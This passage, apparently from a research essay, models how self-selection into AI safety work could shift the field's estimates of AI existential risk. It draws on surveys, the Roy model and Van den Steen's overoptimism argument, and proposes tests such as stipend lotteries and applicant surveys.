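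Admissions decisions are noisy in other ways too. MATS found that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to those ratings. The test might still affect the field's beliefs, because if good coders have better-paid alternatives, selecting them would bring in people who gave up more to apply.

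People in the field disagree over whether fellowships put too much weight on skill. In an online argument about MATS, one critic claimed that half the participants couldn't really explain by the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. A defender from MATS disputed this but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about research ability, and thought this was good. Mentors of an earlier cohort had rated the typical participant's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10. None of these claims includes a risk estimate, so they don't show whether the shift is nearer 0.7 or 1.6.

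### Who was invited to the leaders' summit?

The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, whose median was 25%, had one more stage of selection because its organisers chose whom to invite. The critic who complained of an echo chamber argued that they chose people partly for agreeing with one cluster of views, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices. The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the group was selected for such views and thought this fair for an event about existential risk, but said the attendees still disagreed widely.

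Another commenter listed groups outside the cluster, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, and people around Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented. The same commenter was more worried that the summit mixed a few real leaders with many less influential people, so its averages described neither group.

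The invitations could have moved the median in either direction. Campaigners for a pause are probably more worried than the attendees, and academics probably less. Suppose the critic is right about the 30% and the typical person in the other 70% puts the risk at 10%. The average log-odds across everyone would then correspond to a risk of 13%, and the implied ρ at a 1% entry share would fall from 0.29 to 0.17. If the typical person in the other 70% puts the risk at 50%, the average would correspond to 42% and ρ would be 0.41.

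## Who is the right comparison group, and how could the model be tested?

The right comparison group for AI safety researchers is everyone who could have become one, surveyed about AI risk before choosing a career. No published survey seems to cover such a group. People instead compare safety researchers with AI researchers in general or with skilled forecasters, but those people also chose their occupations. In a Roy model, every occupation consists of people who preferred it to the alternatives, so the average risk estimate in any occupation can differ from the population's.

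### The people who stay out

The population's average belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of those who enter and those who don't. If a share $s$ enters, then relative to the population's average,

$$\text{average of those who stay out} = -\frac{s}{1-s} \times \text{mean shift}$$

The table uses a ρ of 0.5 and the same illustrative population as before, with a median risk estimate of 5%.

| Share who enter | Entrants' average (standard deviations) | Average of those who stay out | Typical entrant's estimate | Typical estimate of those who stay out |
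|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.33 | −0.01 | 56% | 4.8% |
| 10% | +0.88 | −0.10 | 30% | 4.0% |
| 30% | +0.58 | −0.25 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 50% | +0.40 | −0.40 | 12% | 2.0% |

Comparing entrants with the people who stayed out exaggerates the mean shift by 1% if 1% enter, but by 43% if 30% do.

AI safety employs far fewer than 30% of AI researchers, but it might employ 30% of a narrower group, such as people who have studied the arguments about extinction closely. Anyone who wants well-informed outsiders to check the field's estimates would look in that group, and many of its most worried members have already gone into AI safety.

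People argued about this after the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave much lower estimates of AI risk than AI experts did. TeddyW's forum post *tetlock on low ai xrisk* reports medians of 0.38% and 3.9% and concludes that everyone should revise their views because superforecasters predict better. One commenter agreed that the experts' figure was suspect, since people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become AI safety experts. Another accepted that people below 1% might not bother with the field, but replied that this "cuts both ways", since forecasters who put the risk above 1% might already have left forecasting for AI safety, which would lower the average among those who remained.

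If ρ is positive, the reply is right that departures would lower the estimates of those who remained, but departures on a plausible scale couldn't produce the gap. Suppose future superforecasters started with the experts' typical estimate of 3.9%, and their log-odds had a standard deviation of 4, which fits the tournament's answers. With a ρ of 0.5, about 71% of them would have had to leave to bring the typical estimate among the rest down to 0.38%. Even if belief alone decided who left, 36% would have had to leave.

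The experts were not a random sample either. According to another comment, 42% of them had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts also didn't work on AI safety, so the tournament is a poor test of what safety researchers believe.

A third commenter objected to explaining the gap by people's incentives, because such explanations are too easy to reverse. Safety researchers gain status if the risk is high, but AI developers gain money and status if people think it is low. The same objection applies to a vague explanation based on selection, but in the Roy model the shift has the same sign as ρ, which researchers can measure.

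### Choosing between three careers

Many people who could do safety research could also build AI or work outside AI. Their risk estimates may affect how much both AI careers appeal to them. An optimist can expect to do a lot of good by building AI, while someone who thinks it could kill everyone has a reason not to build it. If so, a higher risk estimate raises a person's index for safety work and lowers their index for building AI.

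Suppose 1% of the population enters safety work, with a ρ of +0.5, and 10% builds AI, with a ρ of −0.3. If hardly anyone meets the thresholds for both, the usual formula gives each group's average.

| Career | Share of population | Average belief (standard deviations) | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 1% | +1.33 | 56% |
| Building AI | 10% | −0.53 | 1.5% |
| Work outside AI | 89% | +0.04 | 5.5% |

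The safety researchers are 1.86 standard deviations more worried than the builders, and the builders' optimism accounts for more than a quarter of that gap. People outside AI are slightly more worried than the population as a whole, because more optimists than pessimists have gone to work in AI.

Belief also matters more in choosing between the two AI careers than in choosing between either of them and a job elsewhere. In one example, each career's index is the sum of four equally weighted, uncorrelated traits. The two indexes share only belief, which raises the safety index and lowers the building index. A one-standard-deviation increase in belief moves each index by one point, so it changes the difference between them by two. The other traits vary too, but the correlation between belief and that difference is still 0.63, compared with 0.5 in absolute value for either index alone.

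Some people who build AI are worried about it, including staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. If expecting powerful AI leads people into both safety research and building AI, builders might be more worried than people outside AI. Comparing safety researchers with builders would then understate how much selection shifts safety researchers' views.

Field's survey of AI experts allows a rough comparison, although it has no group from outside AI. These are average levels of agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

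| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

If building AI attracted optimists, the views of people in industry should differ most from those of the safety researchers. They do on whether AIs will be tools, but academics differ more on whether we could turn off a badly behaved AI. The differences between academics and industry could again be chance. The safety researchers differ from both groups on every statement, but there were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge. "Industry" also covers far more than the companies building the most advanced models.

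This matters for the earlier estimate that ρ is about 0.29, which compared AI safety leaders with people who had published at AI conferences and so had already chosen AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that career selection may bias such researchers towards low estimates of the risk. If the typical scientist who could have entered AI safety would put the risk at 10% instead of 5%, a ρ of 0.17 would be enough to explain the leaders' median of 25%, assuming the same spread of opinion and a 1% entry share.

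### People choose what they overrate

People who choose to build AI may be too optimistic about it even if they are rational. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to be too optimistic about their own choices. Someone who picks the action they think most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimated than one they underestimated.

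For example, suppose three careers would each do 100 units of good, but people have to guess this, and their guesses are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20. If each person takes the career with the highest guess, they will on average expect it to do 117 units of good, although no guess was biased before they chose. With two careers they would expect 111, and with three careers and errors twice as large they would expect 134.

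*Good Choice, Bad Judgment* tested whether people allow for this, in four studies of students and managers. The participants behaved as if they didn't, so they expected too much of what they chose. The problem was worse when there were more options, when the options' values were more uncertain, and when their true values were closer together. All three conditions seem to hold for someone deciding how to improve the future of AI.

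The overestimate here comes before the choice, unlike in motivated reasoning, where people choose first and then persuade themselves that they were right. A researcher could therefore find the overestimate by asking people before they choose.

Van den Steen's argument applies to safety researchers as much as to builders, but for safety researchers it implies that they overrate the value of their work. They could be overestimating the danger, how much research can reduce it, or both. These two errors push their survey answers in opposite directions.

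Suppose one person thinks the risk of an AI disaster would be 40% without safety research, and that research will halve it. Another thinks the risk would be 25%, and that research will remove four fifths of it. Both think safety research lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, so if each researcher contributes an equal share, they have the same reason to join the field. But if a survey asks how likely a disaster is, the first will answer 20% and the second 5%. The average risk estimate could therefore be low even if the field is full of people who overrate their own research.

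Such beliefs may also last. Van den Steen found that the same mechanism leads people to attribute success to their own choices and blame failure on outside events. In *Skill or Luck?* (2002), an earlier version of the argument, he showed that these biases make it harder to learn from experience. A builder could blame a dangerous incident on a careless customer, and a safety researcher could credit an uneventful year to good safety work.

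### Does a shift mean the field is wrong?

A mean shift doesn't tell us whether the field or the population is closer to the truth.

A survey could find the same average beliefs whether AI safety researchers overestimate the risk or estimate it correctly. In the first case, everyone has the same evidence and their estimates scatter around the right answer by chance. If the more worried people enter AI safety, the gap between the field's average and the population's is entirely error. In the second case, most people have never considered the question and say 5%, while the few who have studied it say 25%, which is correct. If the field recruits only from those few, its average is also higher than the population's, but it is accurate.

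The evidence that worried people know more is weak. Field found that 15% of the experts familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry can also lead to knowledge, since someone who finds the first few papers unconvincing will probably stop reading.

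Kestin and Soares found no such relationship among people who came to a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Before the talk, attendees who had read little about extinction risk and those who had read a great deal gave similar estimates of it. But they had all chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already about 50%. Among people who knew little about the subject, those who were worried may have been much more likely to come than those who weren't.

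Entering the field can also change what people believe. At the Harvard event, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. After about an hour, the 89 people who answered both surveys had raised their average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%. That increase is roughly 0.26 in log-odds, or about a seventh of the gap between AI safety leaders and AI researchers in general.

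The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So hundreds of discussions over a career need not have hundreds of times the effect of one talk. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

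Field gave experts a short passage to read instead, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Working in the field for years is a much bigger change than reading a passage or hearing a talk, so these results can't show how much of the gap arose after people entered it.

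### What one survey can reveal

Economists say that data identify a quantity if only one value of it could have produced the data. Whether a single survey identifies ρ depends on the shape of the distribution of beliefs.

Honore and Heckman showed that if log skills are normally distributed, a single snapshot of earnings identifies the original Roy model, even without data on who works in which sector. Something similar is possible for beliefs. If we know what share of people enter AI safety, we can use the average, spread and lopsidedness of answers to a survey of the field to determine three unknowns: the population's average, its spread and ρ.

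This works only in theory. With four equal traits and 1% entering, the entrants' log-odds would have a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of about 0.009, compared with 0 for a perfect bell curve. Detecting that difference would take answers from roughly 300,000 AI safety researchers, and people's habit of rounding to 10% or 50% would distort the result far more than selection does.

Surveying the population as well as the field removes the need to guess the population's average and spread. The field's average then gives one estimate of ρ and its spread gives another, and under normality the two should agree. For the AI safety leaders, the estimates disagreed, so at least one assumption must be wrong, but the two surveys aren't enough to identify which.

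Honoré and Heckman proved that if skills aren't assumed to follow a bell curve, earnings data from one market can't contradict the Roy model. Mourifié, Henry and Méango (2017) explain in *Sharp Bounds for the Roy Model* that any pattern of earnings could then come from unrelated skills, so the data can't show whether good hunters also tend to be good fishers.

They instead calculate bounds, which are limits that hold whatever the shape of the distribution. One can do the same for beliefs. About 5% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 70% or more. If 30% of AI researchers worked in safety, at most a sixth of safety researchers could be that worried, because 5% is a sixth of 30%. But if only 1% worked in safety, all of them could be that worried, so the bound would not be useful.

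Two good surveys can measure the mean shift without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. But they can't show how much of the shift comes from people who entered because they were worried, people who entered for a related reason, and people who became worried afterwards.

### Changing entry without changing belief

These are easier to separate with something that changes whether people enter the field but not what they believe. Mourifié and colleagues mention examples from earlier studies of education, such as distance to a college and parents' education. For AI safety, a stipend or a visa rule could serve the same purpose.

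Suppose a funder holds a lottery among potential safety researchers and offers the winners a stipend if they enter the field. Without the offer 1% enter, and with it 2% do. Because the lottery is random, winners and losers start with the same beliefs on average. With four equal traits, the average log-odds would be 0.25 among the losers who enter and −0.04 among the winners who enter.

Half of the winners who entered did so only because of the stipend. The other half, who would have entered anyway, average 0.25, and all winners who entered average −0.04, so the first half must average −0.33. That corresponds to a risk estimate of 42%, compared with 56% for people who would have entered anyway. The calculation assumes only that the offer deters nobody from entering and doesn't change anyone's belief before the survey; beliefs don't have to follow a bell curve. If beliefs were unrelated to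 entry, the two groups would have the same average.

Offering one stipend reveals the beliefs of only the people it attracts. Offering a range of stipends, from tiny to very generous, would show how newcomers' beliefs change as the field grows. Similarly, Honore and Heckman point out that earnings data can identify the model without a normality assumption if wages vary enough between markets.

A stipend could affect beliefs if people took it as a sign that experts consider the danger serious, much as the women in Uganda drew conclusions about a job from its advertised pay. People are less likely to read a visa rule that way, but people from different countries may already have different beliefs. A safer test would compare people of the same nationality before and after the rule changed, and check that people whom the rule didn't affect hadn't changed their minds over the same period.

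### Four tests

The table gives the results expected if a single explanation accounted for the whole gap between AI safety researchers and the population. The results for sorting assume that ρ is positive.

| What to measure | Sorting on belief | Learning after entry | Influence from colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and other motives in the field | More negative than in the population | About the same as in the population | About the same, or more positive if colleagues encourage both |
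| Newcomers' beliefs after safety pay rises | Lower than those of earlier newcomers | No change at entry | No change at entry |
| Applicants' beliefs before the hiring decision | Higher than the population's | Same as the population's | Same, unless applicants already know people in the field |
| Beliefs before and after entry | High before, with no further change | Average before, then changing with the evidence | Average before, then moving towards colleagues' views |

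The correlation test is the easiest to run because one survey of the field could supply half the data. If four equally weighted, uncorrelated traits determine entry, Berkson's paradox implies a correlation of about −0.29 between belief and concern. A survey of around 90 respondents would have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. If belief counts only half as much as each of the other traits, the correlation shrinks to −0.17, and the survey would need about 270 respondents for the same chance.

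AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers was already within this range. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports it together with a survey of the wider effective altruism community, and covers personality as well as views on alignment. The two surveys included about 375 people in total. A new survey would need to add risk estimates, the pay respondents could get outside the field, and a comparison group of people who don't work in it.

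For the pay test, suppose salaries in safety rose by 30% and the field grew by 70%, as the estimate from Mexico implied. Newcomers would typically put the risk at 43%, compared with 56% for people who entered at the old salaries. Detecting that difference would take about 240 people in each group. If AI had become more alarming in the meantime, newcomers could be more worried despite the higher pay, so the survey would also need to cover the wider population in both years.

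The applicant test would be easy to add to a fellowship's admissions. MATS gets over 2,000 applicants for a single summer, so one question could produce a larger sample than any existing survey of the field. The selection panel must not see the answers, or applicants will write what they think it wants to read. Comparing applicants with the population would show who wants to enter the field, and comparing successful with unsuccessful applicants would show whether the panel favours worried people. But applicants may already have spent months reading about AI risk, which could have raised their estimates.

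Following people from before they enter would help with that. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, used this design to study why self-employed people are too optimistic about money. Employees who later became self-employed already overestimated their short-term finances by more than those who never did, and their optimism grew after the switch, so sorting and the job itself both contributed. A similar study could ask one year's cohort of machine learning students for their risk estimates and ask again five years later. But if 1% of them entered AI safety, a starting group of 10,000 would yield only 100 entrants.

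Learning and social influence are hard to tell apart even with this design, because colleagues pass on both facts and opinions. Randomly assigning people to mentors would help. If people's estimates move towards their own mentor's, whether the mentor is worried or sceptical, social influence is more likely. If people with very different mentors move in the same direction, they are probably responding to shared evidence. Estimates that drift back after people leave the field would also suggest influence, since people usually keep what they have learned.

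A fellowship could measure the combined effect of learning and influence by choosing at random among borderline applicants. If it admitted 100 and turned away 100, the two groups would start with similar beliefs, and both would see the same news about AI over the following year. Any difference in their beliefs at the end, beyond chance, would come from the fellowship. This experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 in log-odds, a little under half the gap between the AI safety leaders and AI researchers in general. Some of those turned away would get into other fellowships, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.
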